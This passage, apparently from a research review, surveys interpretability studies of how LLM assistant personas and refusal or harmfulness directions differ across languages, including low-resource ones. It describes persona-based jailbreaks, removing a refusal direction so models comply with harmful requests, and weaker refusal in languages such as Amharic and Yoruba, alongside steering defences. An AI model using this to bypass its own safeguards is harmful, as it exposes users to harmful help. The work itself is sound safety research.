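Yoo and colleagues then ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl and compared this order with the angle and norm of each language's axis and the default state's score on the English axis. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

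| Model | Cosine with English axis | Norm of axis | Score of default state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

A language's share of the web predicts the geometry of the persona in all three models, but clearly less well in Llama.

Similarity to English vocabulary does not explain the trend in Qwen3-32B. Languages with more English-like basic words had more English-like axes, but the relationship was no longer significant after controlling for web share. Correlations cannot show whether the amount of training text causes the differences.

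Persona vectors are on average twice as long in high-resource languages as in low-resource languages. Smaller hidden states cannot explain the whole difference, because the average hidden-state norm varies only by a factor of about 1.5, from 123.2 in Greek to 183.8 in Chinese. Dividing each axis's norm by the language's average hidden-state norm lowers the correlation with web share only from 0.904 to 0.820. The default assistant therefore seems to be less distinct from the other roles in low-resource languages.

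Most of the axes still represent something like an assistant. The Jacobian lens translates a direction into words, and the best match for the axis was "recommendations" in 15 languages and "policies" in 11. The evidence is weaker for the lowest-resource languages. The best match for Swahili was "subsidies", and the highest-scoring token was a comma for Javanese and an invisible hyphen for Burmese.

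### How much of the difference is noise

Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis repeatedly in each language, and the extractions agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. This is evidence against noise alone making the Swahili axis look different from the English one.

These figures make it possible to correct the cosine between the languages. Suppose that each estimated axis is the true axis plus random noise, and that the noise in every extraction is independent of all the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true axis. The cosine between two extractions in the same language is then the share of the squared norm that belongs to the true axis. Call this share r. An estimated axis has a cosine of √r with the true one, so the observed cosine between two languages is

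observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

For English and Swahili, the corrected value is

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

This kind of noise therefore accounts for very little of the difference. To account for all of it, the noise would have to be large enough that two extractions in Swahili agreed at only about 0.15.

But the correction covers only errors that vary from one extraction to the next. If both Swahili extractions used the same mistranslated question, the error would shift both axes in the same way and not lower their agreement. No native speakers checked the translations. Errors shared by English and Swahili, such as an unrepresentative choice of roles, would make the two languages look too similar.

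The assistant direction also depends on the method used to extract it. In low-resource languages, the persona vector and the Assistant Axis from the same language have an average cosine of only 0.596, although both are supposed to represent the assistant. These persona vectors are about as similar to the English Assistant Axis, with an average cosine of 0.604. In high-resource languages, the corresponding figures are 0.771 and 0.725. Changing the method within a low-resource language can therefore change the direction about as much as changing the language, so a low cosine between the Swahili and English axes does not mean that Swahili has one well-defined assistant direction that differs from the English one.

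The data also suggest that English differs from the other languages by more than noise. Among the 29 languages other than English and Chinese, the average cosine between pairs of axes is 0.785, while their average cosine with English is about 0.75. If English and these languages shared the same true axis and differed only in noise, the 29 should agree best with English, which has the least noisy axis. One possible cause is that the English prompts are originals and all the others are translations by the same model. Another is that the model represents English somewhat differently from other languages, as LLaMA2-chat did for moral values.

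### Does the model role-play less fully?

The axis depends on role-play, and Qwen3-32B plays roles less well in low-resource languages. The judge gave the top rating to 82.4% of role-play answers in high-resource languages but to only 37.9% in low-resource ones. If a Swahili "pirate" still sounds much like an assistant, its hidden states will be close to the default state and the axis will be short. The model could have the same assistant persona in high- and low-resource languages and differ only in how well it plays the other characters.

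Using only the top-rated answers should remove much of this effect, but it leaves low-resource languages with about half as many role vectors. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all answers, which gave every language the same number of role vectors. The correlations with web share hardly changed, at 0.774 for the angle and 0.908 for the norm.

This rules out the number of role vectors as the cause, but not weaker role-play, because the unfiltered averages for low-resource languages contain more answers that are only partly in role. The filtered averages avoid that problem only if the judge applies the same standard in every language and all answers rated 3 are equally in character. A Javanese answer rated 3, or "fully" role-played, might have fewer of the character's habits of speech than a German answer with the same rating.

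The researchers also examined the default state, which involves no role-play and no judge. Its cosine with the English default state again rose with web share (rank correlation 0.865), as did its norm (0.607). The results were almost the same when they used only the first 96 tokens of each answer, so differences in length are not the cause. But a default state is an average of hidden states, not a difference between two averages, so it retains everything specific to the language. A Swahili default state could differ from the English one because the text is in Swahili, even if the persona is the same.

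A better test would match the strength of role-play across languages. Native speakers could rate how strongly each answer expresses its role, and researchers could compute each language's axis from answers with the same distribution of ratings. If weak role-play caused the short axes in low-resource languages, this matching would bring their norms closer to that of the English axis.

### The Chinese exception

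Chinese has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl in the study, but its axis in Qwen3-32B has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average cosine with the 29 other non-English axes is 0.509. The Chinese axis is also the longest of all 31, with a norm of 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, so weak separation cannot explain the low cosines. The default state in Chinese scores higher on the English axis than the default state in any other non-English language. The Chinese assistant is therefore very distinct from other roles, but in an unusual direction.

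Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant persona is partly one of rule-following. They cite earlier work in which Qwen3 models refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answered them falsely, despite having the relevant knowledge. In their own harmful-request test, no unsteered Chinese answer received the top harmfulness rating. The Jacobian lens also returned "adherence" as one of the words at the assistant end of the Chinese axis.

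That last piece of evidence is weak, because "adherence" appears next to German and Spanish words about sex, which have no obvious connection with an assistant. Another possible explanation is that the axes partly represent a change of style or language, which may be different when the model is already writing Chinese. In most languages, the words at the role-playing end are largely literary Chinese, such as those for "eternal" and "ancient", but for Chinese they are casual English words such as "really" and "funny".

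### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis for a safety intervention called activation capping. Ordinary steering adds the same push to every hidden state, whereas capping acts only when the score falls below a threshold τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

h′ = h + max(τ − score(h), 0) × v

If the threshold is 20, a hidden state with a score of 25 is unchanged, while one with a score of 12 moves 8 units towards the assistant. Although the method is called capping, it sets a minimum here. In Qwen3-32B, capping layers 46–53 of 64 worked best. Across Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the best settings reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of general ability.

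The choice of threshold matters for other languages because the threshold is close to the default assistant's average score in English. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of scores for 912,000 answers, both default and role-played. A small shift in the default state can therefore be enough for capping to change it.

Yoo and colleagues found that, averaged over those eight layers, the default states of all 30 other languages lie below the English threshold, usually further below for languages with less text. A cap that leaves an average English answer unchanged would therefore push an average Swahili answer towards the English assistant even when nothing has gone wrong. The cap would act constantly in these languages, and most strongly in those whose own axes match the English one least. The study did not test how capped models behave, so it is unknown whether the extra push would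 damage answers or make them safer.

A low score could have either of two causes. Yoo and colleagues suggest that in low-resource languages the default state is already closer to role-play, so a smaller shift is enough to turn the assistant into another character. This would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in these languages. But the cause may instead be a constant vector for each language, as in the imaginary language with shifted scores. In that case, a separate threshold for each language would solve the problem.

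To test their view, the researchers measured the distance along the English axis between each language's default state and its most harmful unsteered answers. Both are in the same language, so a constant vector cancels out. The distance averaged 8.0% of the hidden-state norm in high-resource languages, 7.2% in medium-resource ones and 5.7% in low-resource ones. Each average covers only two or three languages, and the 95% confidence intervals for the high- and low-resource groups overlap slightly.

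Measuring Swahili answers along the English axis could produce the same pattern, because the two languages' axes point in different directions. The cosine between them is 0.378, so if a Swahili answer moves 10 units away from the assistant along the Swahili axis, its score on the English axis falls by only 3.8. The answer would seem to have moved less than an English one even if it had moved just as far. Measuring the distance along each language's own axis would help to separate the two explanations.

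### What the different axes do to behaviour

Yoo and colleagues also compared steering with the English axis to steering with each language's own axis. They used 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages (three languages from each resource level), with a jailbreak that asks the model to play an unscrupulous character. They scaled the steering strength to each language's average hidden-state norm, which removes the simplest kind of size mismatch. Another model judged whether each answer gave clear, useful help with the request.

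Without steering, 51.1% of answers did. Steering towards the assistant lowered the figure to 22.9% at a strength of 0.75, and steering away raised it to 57.7% at −0.50.

The choice of axis made only a small difference. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than the English axis, averaged over the negative strengths. When they steered toward it, the own-language axis reduced harm slightly more at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant only at a strength of 0.25, where it was 1.8 percentage points.

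A gap of two points is small compared with the 28-point fall from steering towards the assistant, but larger relative to the rise of under seven points from steering away. If only movement along a language's own axis mattered, the effect of a push along the English axis would be proportional to the cosine between the two axes. That cosine averages about 0.73 across the three resource levels, so using the English axis would lose roughly a quarter of the effect. The expected loss would be nearly two points when steering away, close to the observed gap. It would be about seven points when steering towards the assistant at full strength, yet strong pushes along either axis reduced harm by similar amounts.

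The component that the two axes share may therefore produce most of the safety improvement. The result could also have less to do with the persona, because a strong push along any axis can make the text incoherent, and incoherent text does not count as useful help. The figures are also averages over nine languages, so smaller gaps in Italian and Vietnamese could mask a larger one in Swahili or Javanese. Developers can reasonably start with an English axis for steering, but an English threshold is a poor starting point for capping.

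### Asymmetric transfer of traits

For a single trait, the language the direction comes from may matter. According to Yoo and colleagues, Kim and Kang (2026) report in *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric* that persona vectors for evil transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round.

This asymmetry could come from the quality of the source vector, because a Swahili vector contains more noise than an English one, whichever language it is used to steer. Vector length could also matter. The assistant persona vectors were half as long in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, so at the same strength they shift the model's activations half as far. Scaling all vectors to the same length would show how much of the asymmetry remains. The angle between the vectors cannot explain the asymmetry alone, because the cosine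 between English and Swahili is the same in both directions.

Directions for moral values showed a similar asymmetry, and Xu and colleagues report that differences in how well models recognise the concepts in each language do not fully explain it. Ivanova observed asymmetric transfer for refusal in a single Qwen model, and cautions that it may be specific to Qwen. Figures of speech in Qwen3-8B showed the reverse pattern, transferring better from Bengali than to it. Transfer depends on both the quality of the source direction and how readily output in the target language responds to it, and for a given pair of languages these two factors can favour transfer in opposite ways.

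### Moving personality through the weights

Traits can also cross languages through a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on English dialogues that express a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. They then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a personality vector. Unlike a persona vector, which is a direction among the model's hidden states, a personality vector is a change to the model itself.

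To transfer the trait, they used a Korean model that other developers had fine-tuned from the same Llama model. They combined the two sets of changes:

new weights = original weights + 0.6 × (Korean changes) + 1.4 × (personality vector)

Before merging, they randomly dropped some of the changes and enlarged the rest, which reduces interference between the two sets. They did the same with a Chinese model. The merged models then answered a personality questionnaire in interview form, and GPT scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for extraversion. The English row shows results for the fine-tuned models without merging.

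| Language | Low-extraversion version | Before the change | High-extraversion version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Korean | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 |
| Chinese | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

Steering toward high extraversion transferred well, raising the score by 1.29 points in Korean and 1.50 in Chinese, compared with 1.68 in English. Steering toward low extraversion hardly transferred, lowering the score by 0.15 points in Korean and 0.12 in Chinese, compared with 0.85 in English. Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode personality traits and not just English wording. This fits the results for high extraversion much better than those for low extraversion.

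Part of the effect may also not be specific to any one trait. All ten personality vectors resemble one another, with cosines above 0.3, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the conversational style the training dialogues share. Merging also requires a model already fine-tuned for the target language from the same original model. Such models are easy to find for Korean and Chinese, but much harder to find for languages with little text.

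## Refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages

A chat model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse one in English but still answer its translation in Swahili or Amharic. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured this gap in three open models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

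Researchers disagree about why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. A model may not represent a Swahili request as harmful, or it may represent the harm but answer anyway. The answers look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from the model's hidden states. The model needs more training in the first case but may need only an adjustment in the second.

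### How large the gap is

The requests come from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues built by machine-translating English requests into 13 languages (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025). The harmful requests come from published safety tests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages and tested each language with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

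| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

The low-resource averages hide large differences. Gemma-2 refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen2.5 refused 4.4% in Amharic.

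The measured refusal rates also depend on how the answers are classified. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and classified them with WildGuard, a moderation model. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the untranslated answers. On the same Yoruba requests, Gemma-2's refusal rate is 43% with WildGuard and 67% with GPT-4o-mini, and Qwen2.5's is 26% and 44%. In English, the two methods agree to within six percentage points for every model. People who checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels in low-resource languages agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly counted an answer as a refusal.

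Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled or irrelevant text, and text in the wrong language, as non-refusals unless it clearly declined the request. A model that writes poor Amharic can therefore have a very low refusal rate without giving much harmful help. The difference in danger between languages is probably smaller than the difference in refusal rates.

### Directions for refusal and for harmfulness

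Two slightly different directions appear in this debate. For a refusal direction, Wang and colleagues use only harmful requests that the model tends to refuse. They judge this from the first token of the answer, because refusals in a given language often begin with the same few words, such as "Sorry" in English:

refusal score = log P(refusal tokens) − log P(all other tokens)

The score is positive when refusal tokens have more than half the probability. The researchers discard harmful requests with negative scores, sample 128 of the rest and 128 harmless requests, and compute the difference of means.

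A harmfulness direction is computed from all harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses them. In English, this uses nearly the same examples as a method limited to refused requests, because the model refuses almost everything harmful. In a language where the model refuses few harmful requests, the two methods can give different results. Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages together and scaled it to length 1.

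A model has to detect harm before it can refuse a request as harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) tested these two steps separately in Indic languages, using a model that activates only some of its components for each token. Adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50–78%), but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful cases. The effect was strongest in layers 5–10 and had weakened considerably by layer 14. A refusal direction taken from the point where the answer begins separated refusals from other answers well, but did not reliably change the model's answers.

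In low-resource languages, the model can still refuse harmful requests when the harm signal is strong enough at the right layer. When the unsteered model fails to refuse, either this signal is too weak or it has too little effect on the layers that determine refusal.

### Is the refusal direction universal?

Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal direction is nearly the same in every safety-aligned language, meaning one in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. They compared 14 languages and found the directions approximately parallel. Removing a refusal direction from the hidden states makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai all had this effect across the safety-aligned languages.

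Adding the direction has the opposite effect. With the English direction, Gemma-2-9B stopped complying with harmful requests altogether in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai gave similar results.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study, so it was uncertain whether the exception concerned Yoruba or low-resource languages in general. Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding the English direction changed the share of harmful requests that the model complied with as follows:

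| Language | Before | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 |

In Bashkir and Tajik, as in Yoruba, the English direction prevented about half of the harmful answers. That is a large effect for a direction taken from another language, but it leaves the model far less safe than in English. The direction may be partly wrong for these languages, or it may have been applied too weakly. Wang and colleagues' method uses strengths of at most 1, and Ivanova adopted the method, so neither study shows what a higher strength would do.

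Ivanova also extracted directions from the three languages. The Belarusian direction had a strong effect in English, Belarusian and Tajik and a weaker one in Bashkir, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work reliably in any language. She concludes that universality holds among languages where the model is at least partly safe, but fails when the direction comes from a language in which the model hardly refuses.

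This conclusion is a little too strong for the Tajik direction. Ivanova tested it only by removing it, which raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. Removing the Bashkir direction had less effect, raising compliance from 25% to 44% in Belarusian and hardly changing it in English. In Bashkir and Tajik, removal could raise compliance only slightly, because the model already complied with about nine requests in ten. Nobody has yet added the Bashkir or Tajik direction to see whether it can produce refusals.

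A shortage of refusals may explain why these two directions are poor. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training requests per language. If the filter keeps only requests that the model refuses, refusal rates of 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik would leave about 31 and 21 requests instead of 128. The average of so few examples is noisy. A harmfulness direction needs no filter, so it would avoid this problem, and comparing it with the refusal direction in Bashkir would test the explanation.

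How closely the refusal directions match across languages also depends on the layer. The Bashkir and English directions are almost perpendicular at layer 30, where the English one works best, but they match better at layers 35–40. Tajik matches English better at layers 20–25. Ivanova therefore describes the refusal signal in these languages as displaced to other layers rather than absent. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and is least confident about the Bashkir ones, so translation errors may have further weakened the Bashkir direction.

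### The case for language-specific geometry

The strongest evidence against a shared representation of harm comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), which studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version adapted to local culture and usage. The researchers could then test whether a failure came from the language or from the cultural content.

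The researchers took the hidden state of the last token and computed the difference between the average harmful and average harmless request in each language. With e for the English difference and t for the difference in the target language, they measured how much of the English signal remains:

retained component = (e · t) / (e · e) × 100%

This is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in the target language, divided by the same gap in English. All scores are computed with the English direction. A value of 100% means the gap is as wide as in English, and a negative value means harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. The table gives the values at layer 16 for the literal translations.

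| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama has a gap more than a tenth as large as the English one. The values for the culturally adapted requests differed by at most 3.2 points, so cultural content explains little of the loss at this layer. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models lack a universal representation of harm and that their safety geometry is mostly specific to each language.

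The loss comes more from the angle than from the length. The retained component is the cosine between the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Dividing the reported values by the cosines gives lengths between 28% and 60% of the English one. The cosines are between −0.15 and 0.15, except for Swahili in Llama, where the cosine is 0.46. Harmful and harmless requests therefore differ in the hidden states of these languages, but along a direction largely unrelated to the English one. Testing each language's own direction on new examples would show whether that difference represents harm or something incidental, such as the topics of the questions.

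More African text alone does not seem to solve the problem. Oppong and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with AfriqueQwen, a Qwen model adapted to African languages. In both models, the hidden states for Hausa, Twi and Amharic formed separate clusters, away from those for the harmful English requests. Native speakers judged that AfriqueQwen understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well, but it often repeated itself and sometimes inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers. Qwen2.5 was generally safe in English but not in the African languages. It switched from Twi to French, Wolof or Yoruba, and from Amharic to Chinese or Japanese.

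AfriqueQwen also answered harmful requests in English, which Qwen2.5 usually refused. Because AfriqueQwen is unsafe in English, it cannot be used to test whether a model's safety in English would carry over to Hausa if the model knew Hausa better. A fairer comparison would use two models that refuse equally well in English and differ only in how much African text they were trained on.

Oppong and colleagues also measured how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal in English or the target language. The average probability was about 1%. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently, and models that write unstable Twi or Amharic would give any fixed phrase a low probability.

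In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili. This shows only that the model understood the language and topic. The researchers infer that it understood the request but failed to pass this understanding on to its refusal mechanism, though it could instead have represented the request as an ordinary one.

### The case that models recognise harm

Aziz and colleagues tested recognition more directly by using the harmfulness direction from high-resource languages to score requests in the other languages. The AUC exceeded 0.85 in most languages and was far above chance even in the weakest low-resource cases. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. The hidden states therefore contain information about harm when the model fails to refuse, and this information lies along a direction that affects refusal in high-resource languages.

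However, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages in all three models. The researchers then added the direction at increasing strengths. This restored many refusals, but Qwen2.5 needed a higher strength in lower-resource languages to reach its highest refusal rate. They conclude that the information is present but the scores are too low to trigger a refusal reliably.

The direction may detect topic or style instead of harm, as in Xu and colleagues' study, because the harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from different datasets. A model could separate the two sets by a few words about weapons or hacking while understanding little of the rest. This is plausible because the models scored only 23% to 35% on a translated multiple-choice knowledge test in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. Guessing would give about 25%.

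Two other test sets provide some reassurance. MultiJail contains harmful requests that native speakers translated, and IndoSafety contains requests that native speakers of Indonesian and related languages wrote or edited, including ones about local religious and ethnic tensions. The best classifiers for Gemma-2 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests) of 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety, while the best for Llama reached 0.765 and 0.713. The harmless requests still came from PolyRefuse or from translations of its English ones, so a difference between datasets could have helped the classifiers again. Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, written by the same people, would make a stricter test.

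### How a shift in scores can prevent refusal

A model can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and still refuse only half of the harmful ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that harmful requests score 2 on average in English and harmless ones score 0. In another language, every score is lower by 1, so the averages are 1 and −1. The scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7.

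The AUC depends only on the distance between the averages relative to the spread:

AUC = Φ(2 / (0.7 × √2)) ≈ 0.98

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The result is the same in both languages. But suppose the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 1, a threshold that suits English.

| Language and threshold | AUC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
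|---|---|---|---|
| English, threshold 1 | 0.98 | 92% | 8% |
| Other language, threshold 1 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Other language, threshold 0 | 0.98 | 92% | 8% |

Moving the threshold to 0 restores the English result without any new information about harm, and adding 1 to every score has the same effect. A developer can move the threshold of an external monitor, but cannot simply reset the one inside the model's later layers. This fits the finding that low-resource languages need a stronger push, since part of the push only makes up for their lower starting scores. The default state's scores on the Assistant Axis were also lower outside English.

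Under a pure shift, refusals of harmless requests should also become rarer, as they do in the second row of the table. In Aziz and colleagues' data, they instead rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for part of the rise, but the low-resource average without it is still 6.5%. The models' refusals must therefore have become less closely tied to harm as well as less frequent.

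Languages differ in this respect. Llama refuses 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 38.6% in Swahili, while its refusals of harmless requests stay below 1% in both. The drop in Swahili could be mostly a shift. Qwen2.5 in Amharic refuses 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals seem unrelated to harm. In Yoruba it refuses 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. Some of these refusals may be replies that the model cannot help because it does not understand, which the judge would also count as refusals.

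The gap between the groups can also narrow. If only the harmful average fell to 1 in the example and the harmless average stayed at 0, the AUC would be 0.84. The best threshold, 0.5, would flag 76% of harmful requests and 24% of harmless ones. An AUC of around 0.85 is therefore good evidence that a model represents something related to harm, but no threshold would make the model as safe as it is in English. Aziz and colleagues mainly describe a fall in the harmful scores, so real languages probably combine a shift with a narrower gap.

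### Poor clusters and good rankings

Wang and colleagues explain the failures in Yoruba and other languages by weak separation. Their measure is the silhouette score, which compares two distances for each hidden state. If a is its average distance to hidden states in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a dataset is the average over all hidden states. It is close to 1 when the two groups form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama it is 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. Ivanova found 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir.

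A low silhouette does not mean that a direction ranks requests badly. The distances depend on every number in the hidden state, while the AUC depends only on the score along one direction. Suppose that the invented scores come from hidden states with 2,304 dimensions. The groups' averages are 2 apart along one dimension and identical along all the others, and the standard deviation is 0.7 along each. The typical distances are then

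a ≈ √(2 × 0.49 × 2,304) ≈ 47.52

b ≈ √(2 × 0.49 × 2,304 + 2²) ≈ 47.56

The silhouette score is about 0.001, yet the direction ranks harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98. Differences in topic, length and phrasing add to the distances both within and between the two groups, which obscures the difference in harmfulness. Bashkir's score of 0.046 is therefore compatible with the model recognizing harmful requests well, but does not demonstrate it.

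The silhouette score also predicts refusals poorly. In Llama, Yoruba has a higher score (0.32) than German, but the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba requests lie close together, which raises the score even though they are not far from the harmless ones.

Their pictures of the hidden states are more informative. Harmful requests that the model answered lie between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it refused, as one would expect if refusal depends on a threshold and the answered requests fall just short of it. On this point, their data fit Aziz and colleagues' account better than the paper's own emphasis on clusters.

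### Which findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared angles and clusters, while Aziz and colleagues compared rankings along a single direction. The same model can have nearly parallel directions, poor clusters and good rankings.

The results from Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those from Aziz and colleagues. For Amharic, Oppong and colleagues found a negative retained component in both Llama and Qwen2.5, while Aziz and colleagues report separation far above chance in models from the same two families. A small positive component could still go with a good AUC if the scores had little spread. But when the component is negative, harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, which puts the AUC below 0.5, at least when the two groups have similarly shaped distributions.

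Several differences in method could be responsible. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where their direction most influenced refusal, which was layer 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen2.5 and 20 in Gemma-2. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues used one from ten languages, which should contain less that is specific to English. The requests also differed. PolyRefuse has many blunt instructions to do something criminal, whereas Oppong and colleagues used questions from a dataset covering a range of harms. Scoring both sets of requests with both directions in the same model would show which difference matters.

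The rest of the disagreement is about the word "recognise", which can mean that a model represents harm or that it also uses the representation. In the first sense, Aziz and colleagues' models recognise much of the harm they fail to refuse. In the second, they fail to recognise the harm in a request whose score is too low to trigger refusal, though one could equally say that they treat the request as less harmful. The experiments do not distinguish between these descriptions, but under either one it makes sense to try raising the score before retraining the model.

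### Steering and false refusals

Raising the score of every request is risky because it makes the model refuse harmless requests too. In the invented example, adding 1 to every score in the other language gives the same result as in English. Adding 2 makes the model refuse 99.8% of harmful requests, but also half of the harmless ones.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* presents a method that imposes the English refusal direction while a model processes requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The method needs no examples from those languages. It restored refusals in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with little damage to responses to harmless requests, but it made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless request. Replacing the direction with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder avoided this problem.

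The method failed in Arabic in all four models tested, at every strength. The study attributes this to geometry because Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% of harmful requests in Arabic without steering, which left plenty of room to improve. But Aziz and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 82.5% for the same model in Arabic, and Wang and colleagues' figures imply about 84%. Because these baselines differ so much, the study's prompts or its way of counting refusals may be responsible for the Arabic result.

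A fair evaluation therefore has to count both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues use selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Selectivity is 0 for a model that refuses everything and for a model that refuses nothing.

### A classifier that needs few examples

To limit false refusals, Aziz and colleagues steer each request according to whether a classifier considers it harmful. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and has four steps:

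1. They compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages. Together, these directions span a space of ten dimensions.
2. They describe each request by its ten coordinates in that space and train a logistic classifier on them. The training data are requests from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones from the target language.
3. They choose the classifier's threshold on the same data.
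4. If the classifier labels a new request harmful, they add the shared harmfulness direction at one layer. Otherwise they take that direction out, which makes a false refusal less likely.

The strength of the push is the upper quartile of the scores for harmful requests in high-resource languages, minus the lower quartile of the scores for harmless requests in those languages. In the invented example this is about 2.9, which is enough to raise any request the classifier flags to well above the model's threshold. Whether the model refuses then depends only on the classifier, which can have a separate threshold for each language.

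Even one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved the threshold. With so few examples, adjusting the threshold of the shared direction usually worked better than computing a new direction from the target language. A few examples can determine the threshold much more precisely because it is a single number, while a direction consists of thousands. Using ten dimensions instead of one helped a little more, raising the F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, from 0.776 to 0.810 when averaged over models and numbers of examples.

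The researchers compared the result with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which they adapted to the same training data. CAST also steers only when a condition holds, and AdaSteer varies the steering strength by request. The table shows average selectivity in six low-resource languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Average |
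|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Classifier without target-language examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Classifier with 32 examples of each kind | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST with the same examples | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer with the same examples | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

Compared with no steering, the classifier raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. This comparison is more informative than the one with the other methods, because CAST did no better than the unmodified models and AdaSteer did much worse. With AdaSteer, Llama refused about 89% of harmful requests and about 88% of harmless ones.

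Without target-language examples for calibration, the classifier made Llama less selective than the unsteered model, but adding them raised selectivity above the unsteered level in all six languages. In Gemma-2, examples from one low-resource language helped almost as much in another, with an average F1 of 0.908 compared with 0.912 in the same language. In Llama, average F1 was only 0.628 in another language compared with 0.804 in the same one, so it needs examples from the target language.

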